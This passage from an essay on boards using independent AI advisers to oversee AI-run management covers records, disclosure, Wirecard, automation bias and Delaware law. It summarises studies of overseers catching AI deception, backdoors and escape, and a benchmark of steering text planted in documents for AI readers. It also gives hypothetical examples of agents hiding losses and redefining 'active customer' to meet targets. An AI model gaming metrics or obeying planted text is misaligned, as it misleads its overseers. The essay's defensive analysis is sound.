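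A fixed correlation also doesn't account for the possibility that management's agents are trying to deceive the adviser. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models play games in which an overseer tried to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger on the Elo scale. In chess, which uses the same scale, a player with that advantage should score about ten points out of every eleven.

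| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden traitor in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a harmful feature hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

These estimates come from older models and assume a chain of overseers in which each model checks a slightly stronger one. They are too pessimistic for a company whose agents make honest mistakes. But a board can still learn from the differences between the games. In the main debate test, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. A weaker adviser may therefore do best when another model argues against management's proposal and the adviser decides which side is right.

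At present, a board can probably change provider without losing much performance. The three leading models that Peng and colleagues compared scored between 85.0 and 89.4 on the agents' logs. Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download, scored 84.3 on the logs and came second of 18 models on research reports. If the board ran such a model on its own computers, no provider could switch it off or read the directors' questions, but the board would need a technician who didn't report to management.

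A board that chose a different model from management's would give up more skill if management had a model that nobody else could buy, or one trained for years on the company's own operations. The board could instead use two advisers, a copy of management's model for its skill and a different model for its independence, and look most closely at the cases where they disagree. When the advisers agree, directors may feel more confident than the evidence justifies.

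Choosing a different model does not help if both sides work from the same mistaken premise. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that a group of models of any size still judges work against a specification it did not write and cannot question. If management decides what counts as a sale, or supplies the only copy of an invoice, advisers from three different providers can all reach the same wrong answer.

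## Who controls the data the adviser sees?

An adviser learns about a company from its records, which management usually creates and organises. Management also usually decides who may read them. Before a director can learn of an event from the adviser, someone has to record the event, classify it and store the record. The adviser then has to have permission to search for the record, find it and report what it says. Management can change or lose the fact at any of these six steps, often without meaning to.

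### From the event to the director

Suppose a supplier delivers 2,000 glass lamps to the online homeware retailer from the earlier examples, and 300 of them, worth $15,000, arrive broken. If the delivery form has a box only for the number of lamps that arrived, a busy warehouse worker will enter 2,000. Management may have left out a box for damage by oversight or because it preferred not to have the number. Either way, there will be no record of the breakage for the adviser to find.

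If the worker does report the damage, the retailer's agents have to classify it. They could treat the $15,000 as a claim against the supplier, as a cost of goods, or as a "stock adjustment" along with thefts and counting errors. An agent with a margin target might pick whichever category keeps the loss out of the margin, and another agent might pick the same category because it used it last time.

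The worker's photographs may sit in a chat channel that deletes messages after 30 days. Companies have ordinary reasons to delete old messages, such as cost and privacy, but a manager who expects awkward questions can also move a conversation to such a channel. AI agents add another risk, because an agent that shortens its log to save space also decides what the summary contains.

Management may let the adviser search the ledger but not the warehouse chat, reasonably, because the chat contains personal information about staff. Directors may have a legal right to inspect records that their adviser has no permission to open. Even when the adviser has permission, the search tool may return only the 20 closest matches, and whoever runs the tool decides how it ranks them. A search for "damaged stock" could miss an entry called "August adjustment". Management can also describe the loss as a "minor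 inventory variance", and the adviser may repeat that phrase or leave the item out of its summary.

Small losses at each step add up. If each of the six steps preserves 90% of the important facts, and the steps fail independently, only about 53% of those facts reach the directors. A better adviser mainly improves the last two steps, searching and wording. If it did both perfectly, the share would rise to 66%.

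### Text written for AI readers

Companies already adjust their wording for machines. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* studied the official filings of companies that could expect many machine downloads. They avoided words that algorithms count as negative more than words that only dictionaries for human readers treat as negative. Their executives also sounded more positive and excited to audio software. Avoiding certain words would probably have less effect on a board-side adviser, because a modern language model doesn't simply count negative words, but the study shows that companies adapt their writing to its expected readers.

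A document can also contain text meant to steer an AI reader instead of informing it. Management could put such text in a report, and so could a supplier who wants an invoice to escape attention. *INFUSE*, a benchmark published in October 2026, tested AI agents from several model families against such attacks. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded when scored by an AI judge, and 15.4% when scored by a fixed automated check. These rates are for agents with no added defences. A board could have its adviser report any passage that appears to address an AI, since there is no reason for an ordinary invoice to contain one.

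### The tech nirvana fallacy

If management chooses the adviser's software and data, it can influence the adviser without resorting to steering text, which is a crude method. Enriques and Zetzsche (2020), in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, made this argument against scholars who expected technology to solve corporate governance's problems or even make boards unnecessary. They thought these scholars were comparing supposedly perfect machines with failure-prone humans. They named the mistake after an older one in economics, comparing real markets with ideal regulation.

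Enriques and Zetzsche argue mainly that technology does not remove conflicts of interest. The executive in charge of a company's technology usually reports to the chief executive or the finance chief, and software suppliers design their products to suit whoever makes the purchase. If executives influence the process by which an algorithm sets their pay, for example, the algorithm will very efficiently find the package that serves them best. In a summary of the article, Zetzsche reduces the argument to one question: "is the human being that selects or controls the firm's tech conflicted?"

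Enriques and Zetzsche also listed technical reasons why AI could not replace a board, but several are now outdated. Corporate AI in 2020 learned mostly from labelled examples. Developers had trained many compliance tools on about half a million emails from Enron, a very unusual company, and smaller firms had too little data to train their own tools. A current model can read an unfamiliar contract without being trained on the company's data.

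They also argued that a yes/no algorithm can't handle misconduct cases that call for discretion. Models can now set out the considerations on both sides of such a case, although Epoch AI's tests suggest they are weaker at judgement than at defined analysis. Enriques and Zetzsche doubted that machines could manage complex dealings with people, such as Wells Fargo's defence of itself before Congress. Mona has since interviewed and hired café staff, but that is much easier.

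Two of their limits remain. Neither human directors nor AI can settle from past data whether a company should enter a new market. An algorithm is also only as good as its data, and a better model will get more out of those data but won't change who selects them.

The Wells Fargo case shows how much it matters which data the adviser receives. The bank admitted to opening about 3.5 million accounts without its customers' knowledge. Enriques and Zetzsche point out that the signs of fraud were visible only in daily operations. A board tool that read quarterly totals would have correctly reported that the number of accounts was growing, but it would have missed those signs.

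### When agents keep the records

Zetzsche's question is about a human, so it needs some adjustment for a company run by AI agents. He considers that case briefly, writing that the problems of corporate governance may disappear if humans hand control to machines, "but by then humans will have more pressing issues to worry about".

I would not count on them disappearing.

An agent instructed to meet a margin target does better by that measure when the records show a healthy margin, even though it doesn't want a bonus. So the question to ask about an AI manager is whether the same system both controls the data and is judged on the results.

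AI management can also reduce the number of separate record-keepers. In a company run by people, warehouse staff, sales staff and accountants keep records for their own purposes. Someone who falsifies a figure has to make it match their records or persuade them to help, and any of them might tell the board. If one system receives deliveries, books the costs, pays suppliers and writes the board pack, its records will tend to agree with each other even when they are wrong. An adviser therefore learns less from comparing them than it would from comparing records kept by different people. Logs of the AI agents' actions partly make up for this if separate software writes them and the agents can't edit them.

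### What silence tells a reader

A manager who can't forge records can still leave some out. Economists have studied how much a reader can infer from the omission. Suppose a flood damages a warehouse, and a surveyor puts the loss at $0, $1, $2, $3 or $4 million, each equally likely. Management can't alter the survey, but can choose whether to show it to the board or withhold it.

If the board took silence to mean an average loss of $2 million, management would publish any smaller loss. Silence would then mean a loss of $2, $3 or $4 million, which averages $3 million, so management would publish a $2 million loss too. That would leave $3 and $4 million, which average $3.5 million, so management would also publish a $3 million loss. Only a $4 million loss would go unpublished, so a sceptical board should treat silence as a loss of that size.

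This reasoning assumes the reader knows what management could have disclosed. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that a reader may not need competing sources to get the full story if the reader is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and what the other side wants. If the reader is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition between sources is not generally enough. A board that doesn't know what to ask therefore can't rely on getting the full story by questioning management's purchasing agent and its sales agent separately.

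Now suppose the board thinks there is a 50% chance that nobody surveyed the warehouse. Silence then has an innocent explanation, and management can hide losses of $3 and $4 million behind it. The board's best estimate after hearing nothing is:

(0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 4) / 0.7 = 2.4

The first term is the probability that no survey exists, multiplied by the average loss. The next two terms cover the results that management would hide, and 0.7 is the total probability of silence. Even a board that reasons perfectly now estimates a $4 million loss at $2.4 million.

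An adviser that can't tell which records exist is in this position, and its reasoning may also be imperfect. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models were poor at noticing missing text, and did worse when less text was missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that models in that benchmark, given the original beside the edited version, scored between 86.2% and 99.5% at spotting added text, but their scores for omissions were 56.9% lower on average. Newer models may do better, but a board's adviser has a harder task because it has no complete original for comparison.

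Models did much better in *AbsenceBench* when a placeholder marked each gap, and a company's records can contain similar clues. If the ledger shows a payment to a surveyor, the adviser can infer that a survey probably exists. If the invoice numbers jump from 4,116 to 4,118, it can ask for 4,117. The adviser also needs to check such items one at a time. In an example from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, an AI judge that read a doctor's note as a whole passed all three versions of it, while checking each fact separately revealed the missing one.

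### A new definition of "active customer"

An agent can also mislead the board by changing a definition, even if no record is missing or false. Suppose the retailer's agents have a target of 8% more active customers by the end of September. Until March, an active customer is someone who paid for an order during the quarter. In April an agent widens the definition to include anyone who signed in to an account. It has a plausible reason, since people who sign in may be about to buy something, and it updates the company's list of definitions.

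| Invented figures | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active customers in the board pack | 100,000 | 104,000 | 108,000 |
| Customers who paid for an order | 100,000 | 92,000 | 85,000 |
| Customers who only signed in | Not counted | 12,000 | 23,000 |
| Sales | $10.0 million | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Sales per active customer in the board pack | $100 | $96 | $93 |
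| Sales per paying customer | $100 | $109 | $118 |
| Different cards charged, from the payment processor | 103,000 | 95,000 | 88,000 |

The adviser counts 108,000 accounts marked "active" in the third quarter. All of them fit the definition on file, and the regional figures add up to the total. Sales divided by customers comes to $93, matching the board pack, so the adviser reports no errors.

The retailer has lost 15% of its paying customers, and the rest are spending more. Directors instead see a growing customer base in which each customer spends a little less, so they might approve a campaign for larger orders to fix a drop in spending that hasn't happened.

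The adviser could have discovered this by comparing the old and new definitions or by counting the customers on invoices. But nothing in the figures gave it a reason to check, and management keeps both sets of records. The board needs an independent record, meaning evidence about the company that management did not create and cannot alter. The company that processes the retailer's card payments has one. Its count of cards doesn't equal the number of customers, because some people use two cards, but it fell by 15% while the board pack showed growth of 8%. Comparing the two trends would show that something needed explaining, even if the adviser had no information about the new definition.

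### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

An independent record is only useful if it reaches the board without passing through management. Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to hold large sums in escrow accounts, where a trustee holds money for someone else. On 22 June 2020 it announced that €1.9 billion of this money was missing, according to the *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator.

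Its auditor, EY, had come close to uncovering the fraud four years earlier. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that EY asked Citadelle, the trustee in Singapore, to confirm the roughly €150 million that Wirecard's accounts showed it holding. Citadelle's director replied in writing that it held no money for Wirecard. When EY asked Wirecard to clarify, the company's head of accounting answered that the trustee had meant only "direct cash", not "trustee cash". The same day, Citadelle sent a new message confirming the €150 million.

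EY had received the right answer, and taking it to management gave management a chance to have it replaced. This is a serious problem with DeNicola and colleagues' advice that directors take any conflict with management's figures to a contact in management. If the conflict is about whether money exists, the board should go back to the outside party first.

EY also relied on the wrong outside party. *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing* (Kahn, 2020), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that from 2016 to 2018 EY accepted screenshots and documents from Wirecard and the trustee as evidence of money at the Singapore bank OCBC. The bank later said that neither had ever had an escrow account there. EY has said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws obliged it to rely on the trustee, and that even the most robust audit may not uncover such an elaborate fraud.

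The trustee, Citadelle, was a separate company but hardly independent. A Singapore court found that its director had issued 13 false letters, covering more than €1.1 billion, to maintain a business relationship with Wirecard executives and an associate. Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026) reports that he received ten years in prison and the associate six and a half, and that both intended to appeal. A Munich court is due to give its verdict on Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two co-defendants on 14 January, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

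The part of the Wirecard case most relevant to an AI adviser is the investigation that the company's supervisory board commissioned in October 2019. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) found only the trustee's letters, and no bank statements, for about €1 billion of payments into escrow accounts between 2016 and 2018. Wirecard supplied more than 200 million sets of transaction data for December 2019. KPMG's interim analysis found no material difference between these data and the accounts, and no significant reason to doubt that the data were authentic.

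An AI adviser could get through 200 million records much faster, but it would still be comparing Wirecard's accounts with data that Wirecard had supplied. KPMG refused to conclude that the revenues existed, and wrote that it couldn't judge the bank confirmations it had seen until the banks sent them directly. Management had also failed to give KPMG a requested declaration that its information was complete, as Geoffrey Smith reported for Investing.com. KPMG could learn from that silence, as Milgrom and Roberts describe, because it knew exactly which document was missing.

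Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) instead stated that an audit had verified these revenues. The company published it seven weeks before admitting that the money was missing. An adviser that reported "no discrepancies in 200 million records" without saying where the records came from could have falsely reassured directors in the same way.

### Getting the answer from the outside party

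Contacting the bank isn't enough if management supplies the bank's address. Parmalat, an Italian food company that collapsed in 2003, had its auditors send a confirmation request to an address that belonged to one of its own lawyers. Brian Fox, a former accountant, told Kahn that auditors often use the contact details their client gives them, and rarely check whether the person who answers is authorized to. Fox founded Confirmation, a network that carries such requests between auditors and banks, so he benefits when people worry about this. But the Parmalat case supports his point, and his network helped uncover a $215 million fraud at the American broker Peregrine.

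A board's adviser would therefore need to get the bank's contact details from outside the company, send its own question and receive the reply without it passing through management's systems. The same method works for other claims, though each record is incomplete.

| Management's claim | Independent record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The company has $3 million in cash | A balance confirmed directly by the bank | Bills due the next day |
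| The number of customers is growing | The payment processor's count of cards charged | Customers who pay in other ways |
| Orders arrive on time | The courier's delivery scans | Goods that customers later send back |
| A supplier owes a $0.5 million rebate | The supplier's own statement of account | Whether the supplier can pay |

The supplier's statement deserves more caution than the bank's, because a supplier that wants next year's contract may confirm whatever management asks it to, as Citadelle's director did. But a supplier has less reason to confirm a false claim that it owes the company a rebate, so its answer about the rebate is more reliable than its answer about how well the company treats it.

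Some important claims have no independent record. No outsider can confirm that a new product is nearly ready, or that an agent considered three other suppliers before choosing one. The adviser can still tell directors which findings rest on outside evidence and which rest only on management's word.

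## Will directors judge better with two AI systems, or defer to both?

Even if the adviser has good data and runs on a different model from management's agents, the directors still have to decide what to do with its findings. Both AI systems can analyse the company in far more detail than the directors can. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. A second system could weaken this bias by giving directors a reason to doubt the first, but it could also strengthen the bias when the two agree.

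### When both systems approve a plan

Suppose a director thinks a plan is 70% likely to be sound before hearing from either system. Each system approves 90% of sound plans and 30% of unsound ones. Out of 1,000 such plans, 700 are sound, and the first system approves 630 of them along with 90 of the 300 unsound ones. Its approval raises the chance that a plan is sound to 630/720, or 87.5%. If the second system's errors are independent of the first's, it approves 567 of those 630 sound plans and 27 of the 90 unsound ones, so approval by both raises the chance to about 95%.

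If the second system repeats the first, it approves the same 720 plans and the chance stays at 87.5%. The director hears two approvals either way and may feel equally sure.

| What the director hears | Sound plans | Unsound plans | Chance that the plan is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system approves | 630 | 90 | 87.5% |
| Both approve, and their errors are independent | 567 | 27 | 95% |
| Both approve, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 599 | 59 | 91% |
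| Both approve, and the second repeats the first | 630 | 90 | 87.5% |
| One approves and the other objects, and their errors are independent | 126 | 126 | 50% |

If an unsound plan would cost the company $10 million, the expected loss is about $0.45 million after two independent approvals and $1.25 million if the second approval only repeats the first. With two different models, the expected loss will usually fall between these figures.

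The director can also count management's opinion twice. Agents normally bring the board only plans they favour, so a director who starts at 70% because management's plans are usually good has already counted management's approval. The adviser's approval is then the only new evidence, so the director should stop at 87.5%.

Trained professionals make a similar mistake. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its signal as independent of their own.

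*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to agreement that carries no information. The researchers asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. The model judged each car once from its photographs, once from its specifications and once from both. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, while others saw all three. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the other two matched.

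Participants still treated agreement between the two verdicts as confirmation. When the verdicts matched, people who could see them followed 80.0% of the correct advice, compared with 70.8% among people who couldn't. But those who could see them rejected only 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% among those who couldn't. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference.

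A board whose adviser uses the same model as management is in much the same position as these participants. Their decisions were slightly better on average for the cars where the verdicts matched, because the AI was better at the task than they were, and the board's decisions might be too. But the board would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, and catching them is the reason for having an adviser.

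People also defer to a unanimous panel of AI models. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), Tsuchiya and Baba had 348 people each make 50 predictions about strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed-daters would want to meet again. Most then saw advice from one, three or five AI models, each right 70% of the time, and could change their answers.

When three models advised on incomes and all three were wrong, people who had started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time. They kept it 60% of the time when one of the three disagreed with the wrong majority. For the other two predictions, they kept the right answer 42% and 32% of the time when all three models were wrong, and 75% and 65% of the time when one disagreed. People also became more confident after unanimous advice and less confident after split advice.

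### When the adviser objects

In the example, if one system approves the plan and the other objects, the plan is 50% likely to be sound. To choose between them, the director would have to know which system is more reliable on this kind of question. But a director with the expertise to work that out from the arguments alone would have little need for either system.

Confidence and fluent writing are poor guides to which system is right, because a language model can produce both for a wrong answer. A track record is better, but a board makes few large decisions and may wait years to learn how each turned out. The most practical approach is often to find a part of the dispute that a layperson can check. The online retailer's directors don't need to know which system is better at accounting if they can read the supplier's rebate terms. They will find it much harder to settle whether customers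 will want the extra $2 million of stock.

Experiments suggest that people who see a second opinion become more sceptical of the first, even when the first is right. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI model that was right on 15. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw another person's opinion. These participants followed less of the AI's wrong advice than the others did, but they also rejected more of its right advice, and their accuracy was not significantly different.

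The researchers told some of the second experiment's 516 participants that the second opinion came from another AI. This label generally made little difference. But when the supposed second AI mostly agreed with the first, people followed about as much wrong advice as those with no second opinion, and were less accurate overall. This condition most closely resembles a board whose adviser usually agrees with management's agents.

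On individual reviews, agreement did not make people follow the AI more, which conflicts with Mishra and colleagues' result. I give more weight to Mishra and colleagues' newer experiment because it made participants look at each car for at least 20 seconds. Half of the people in Lu and colleagues' first experiment finished within 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds for each review of almost 300 words, so they can't have read much. However, directors also read quickly, spending only about 20 seconds on each page of a board pack.

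### AI debate with human judges

Directors could make better use of a disagreement between the two systems by having them argue it in front of the board. AI safety researchers proposed this method, called debate, in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that a judge who couldn't find the right answer alone could still recognise the better argument.

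The newest evidence from human judges is encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims about unfamiliar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge could read the debate in a few minutes.

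Debate raised the share of judges with the right answer from 41.3% to 57.6%, so more than two in five still chose the wrong answer. The starting share was below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers made sure that about half the judges held a mistaken general belief about the subject.

Judges who instead questioned a single AI did not improve, scoring 51.3% before and 48.8% after. This doesn't show that a single adviser is useless, because the researchers told the AI which answer to defend, and half of the assigned answers were wrong. The AI behaved more like management promoting its plan than an adviser trying to find the truth.

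*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had earlier found a similar advantage with claims about COVID-19. Judges' final answers correlated more strongly with the facts after a debate (0.41) than after hearing one AI (0.20). The benefit was clearest for people who already accepted the scientific consensus, while sceptics responded similarly to both formats. A director already convinced that management is right or wrong may be just as hard to persuade.

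Carro and colleagues review other studies that help explain when debate works. In a 2023 experiment, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Without such an advantage, debate has not consistently beaten having the judge answer alone. A 2026 study found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at the task.

Debate has worked best when the judge can't read the source material, and directors can't read millions of log entries. But both AI systems need access to the records. If only management's agents can open them, the board's adviser can't quote them to dispute what those agents say.

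For now, directors have good reason to read the arguments themselves rather than let a cheaper AI judge the debate. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. None of the three small open models improved significantly.

### Do people improve on the AI's answer?

If the adviser is better than the directors at a task, the directors' involvement could make the result worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with non-generative AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

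*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that where people were better than the AI, people working with the AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in October 2026. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. The pattern hardly changed:

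| Comparison, in standard deviations | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The second row for 2026 uses only 171 of the review's 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers made only small checks. But two reviews of almost entirely different experiments had consistent results, so the finding probably isn't due to older technology.

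Mishra and colleagues' participants lost the advantage by overriding the AI in 30.5% of cases. More than two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A theoretical model by Zhong (2025), which Ferreira and Li mention, implies that the AI should typically make the final decision.

A board can't simply adopt that advice, since directors are expected under company law to exercise their own judgement. They also decide questions that have no correct answer, such as how much risk the company should take. The 2026 review suggests dividing the work instead. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the review can't show that the division caused the improvement. A board could let its adviser work out the retailer's true margin, then decide for itself whether to accept a lower margin in exchange for growth.

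### Confidence without knowledge

The experiment whose participants most resembled directors involved nearly 300 managers and executives. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed them recent share prices for the chip company Nvidia and asked for a forecast one month ahead. Half then consulted ChatGPT, and the other half talked to each other. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse. Those who talked to their peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

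All of the forecasts concerned one share, so the experiment can't show that ChatGPT makes executives too optimistic in general. The early 2025 models are also out of date. Still, the participants had business experience, and the experiment compared ChatGPT with discussion among peers, which every board already has.

Boards also need to recognise when they don't know enough to decide. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people across five experiments six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that language models were likely to get wrong, so relying on the AI was nearly always a mistake.

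In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. When the researchers also measured confidence, it rose from 29.6 out of 100 without AI to 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Financial incentives helped a little. In the third study (counting the first experiment and its repeat as one), some people earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. They consulted the AI less often, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. But they declined only 8% of the questions, while people with the same incentives and no AI declined 41%. Displaying the AI's answer automatically instead of on request had much the same effect.

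Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions the AI would get wrong, so their figures don't measure how often a good adviser would mislead a board. The change in people's threshold for answering is worrying for boards because directors can postpone a decision or ask for more evidence, and an adviser that always has a plausible answer could make them do so less often.

### From online participants to a board

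Apart from the executives, nearly all of these participants were members of the public who worked alone on short tasks for small payments. They had no reputation at stake and couldn't consult an expert. Directors have more experience, face more serious consequences and can take weeks over an important decision. These differences should make them more careful, but an acquisition is much harder to judge than a film review, and directors seldom get quick feedback on whether they were right.

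Directors also decide as a group, which can correct individual errors if members think independently. Suppose nine directors each judge plans correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. If all nine instead adopted the opinion of an adviser that is right 80% of the time, each director would judge better than before, but the board would be right only 80% of the time.

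Real directors read the same board pack and influence each other, so they are never fully independent and the true loss would be smaller. But the example shows how an adviser could help each director individually and still harm the board.

Mark Freebairn, who runs the board practice at the search firm Odgers, has a similar worry. He told Birchall that AI could become a new source of groupthink if directors rely too heavily on a tool that few of them understand. He said people assume that AI is impartial, and asked, "How can you test what an algorithm tells you is right?" Freebairn's firm recruits human directors, so he has some commercial interest in the answer.

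The usual reply is that AI can voice dissent that nobody else wants to voice. Birchall describes a chief executive who has AI play an activist investor, a shareholder who buys a stake and demands changes. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a company that administers board meetings, says AI can point out when a director seems to be deciding against the facts.

The executives at Giesswein, the Austrian company that brought ChatGPT into its meetings, had good reason to want their thinking challenged. Harvard Business Review's *When AI Gets a Board Seat* (2025) reports that they had worked together for decades and could almost finish each other's sentences. ChatGPT interrupted their habits most obviously when they discussed closing their factories.

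Tsuchiya and Baba's results also support the case for dissent, since a single dissenting AI made people much more willing to keep a correct answer. But more disagreement is not always better. When five AI advisers split three to two, people's answers did not improve.

Freebairn and the people who want AI to dissent could both be right, because they are describing different uses. An AI can raise an objection for directors to discuss, or it can settle the question and end the discussion. McEnteggart says some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. That seems a poor use for it, because a stalemate means the directors really disagree about a question, and the AI would then decide it for them.

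Discussion among people doesn't reliably improve their judgment either. Carro and colleagues put some judges into groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator, to discuss the debate they had read. Before the discussion, 63.0% had the right answer, and afterwards 62.2% did. The judges were strangers who talked for ten minutes at most, so a board that has worked together for years might do better, or it might just agree sooner without judging any better.

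### Remedies that act on the director

The simplest remedy is for directors to write down their own judgement before they see the AI's, but this does not reliably prevent deference. All of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants recorded an answer first, and most of those whose answer was right still deferred to a panel that was unanimously wrong. In *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), the executives who forecast Nvidia's share price also made a private forecast first. But neither experiment had a comparison group that skipped this step, so people might have deferred even more without it.

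Written judgements also show the chair where directors disagreed before the adviser influenced them. After a few years, they would show whether directors who changed their minds were usually right to do so.

Other ways of reducing deference tend to have drawbacks. Researchers have designed "cognitive forcing" steps that make people think harder before they accept AI advice. Lu and colleagues' review of earlier work found that these steps reduce reliance on wrong advice but can also make people reject more good advice. Training people to understand AI has helped only some of them.

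In Lu and colleagues' third experiment, 336 people got a second opinion only if they asked for one. Across all participants, this had the same mixed effect as before. Those who asked at least once seemed to follow wrong advice less often without rejecting good advice more often, but only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. These people may also have been more careful to begin with. A board could use this approach for difficult plans, but it wouldn't suit the adviser's main job, because directors can't ask about a problem they have never heard of.

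Explanations did somewhat better. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, people who saw them were more accurate, mainly because they followed more of the AI's correct advice, with no clear sign that they got better at spotting its mistakes. The researchers suggest that the explanations described the AI's reasoning without adding evidence about the car. That is another reason for an adviser to show directors its evidence as well as its reasoning.

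Carro and colleagues' results support having directors vote privately after reading both sides. Groups that voted without discussion were right 62.5% of the time, and 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. The weighted result is only slightly better than the 63.0% for individuals in the discussion groups, so the main benefit came from the debate. But judges who were very confident after the debate were right more often. Among those who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, compared with 61% of all judges.

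Letting the AI systems settle their differences before they report would be a mistake. When Carro and colleagues required three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus, the copies' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. The directors would also not see the disagreement, which may be the most useful information the two systems can give them.

The retailer's board could combine several of these steps when its agents propose the $2 million stock order. Before seeing either system's analysis, each director writes down how likely the order is to pay off. The agents and the adviser then each write a 300-word argument, with links to the contract and the sales records. Directors vote privately, state their confidence, and spend the meeting on the points where they differ. If few are confident either way, they can order less or wait for another month of sales.

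## What does company law ask of directors who use an AI adviser?

Directors remain responsible for the board's decisions however good their adviser is, and shareholders or regulators can sue those who neglect the job. The law therefore affects whether directors want an adviser at all. Delaware's law matters most in America, because more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have their legal home there (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Delaware requires every director to be human, so a vote like SKAI's would be unlawful there. Its law is less clear about human directors who act on an AI's advice.

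### Can a director rely on an AI?

Part-time directors can't verify every figure themselves, so Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers, employees and board committees, or on outside experts. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018), directors who rely on an expert must do so in good faith and believe that the advice is within the expert's professional competence. The expert must also have been selected with reasonable care.

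The statute, as quoted by the law firm Skadden (2014), refers to such an expert as "any other person". In Delaware's statutes, "person" ordinarily means a human being or an organisation such as a company, so an AI system probably doesn't qualify. Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill on AI-run companies, adds AI agents to the ordinary definition of "person" for one limited purpose. The addition would be unnecessary if the definition already covered them. This is only a hint, since drafters often add words to be safe, and the courts don't seem to have settled the question.

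A board can avoid the problem by relying on people who use AI. If it hires an accounting firm that runs the adviser, checks its findings and signs the report, the directors are relying on the firm. A technician who only forwards the adviser's output would be a weaker choice, because accounting is outside a technician's expertise.

A director's private chatbot fits Section 141(e) worst. The section covers reports "presented to the corporation" by someone selected "by or on behalf of the corporation", and a summary that one director generates at home meets neither condition.

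Management by AI agents could also weaken a protection that directors now take for granted. Directors can rely on the board pack because officers and employees present it, but an AI agent is probably neither. If agents write the pack, directors would need a human officer to present it, or a court willing to treat it as a company record. An officer who approved 600 pages without reading them might satisfy the wording of the law, but directors who knew this would struggle to show that they had relied on the pack in good faith.

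The statute promises that directors who meet every condition will be "fully protected", but they may get less than that. In a later article, Skadden explains that a conscientious director might expect protection from both damages and reputational harm, but that the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Rural Metro* decision exposed a gap in that protection.

### The right to inspect records

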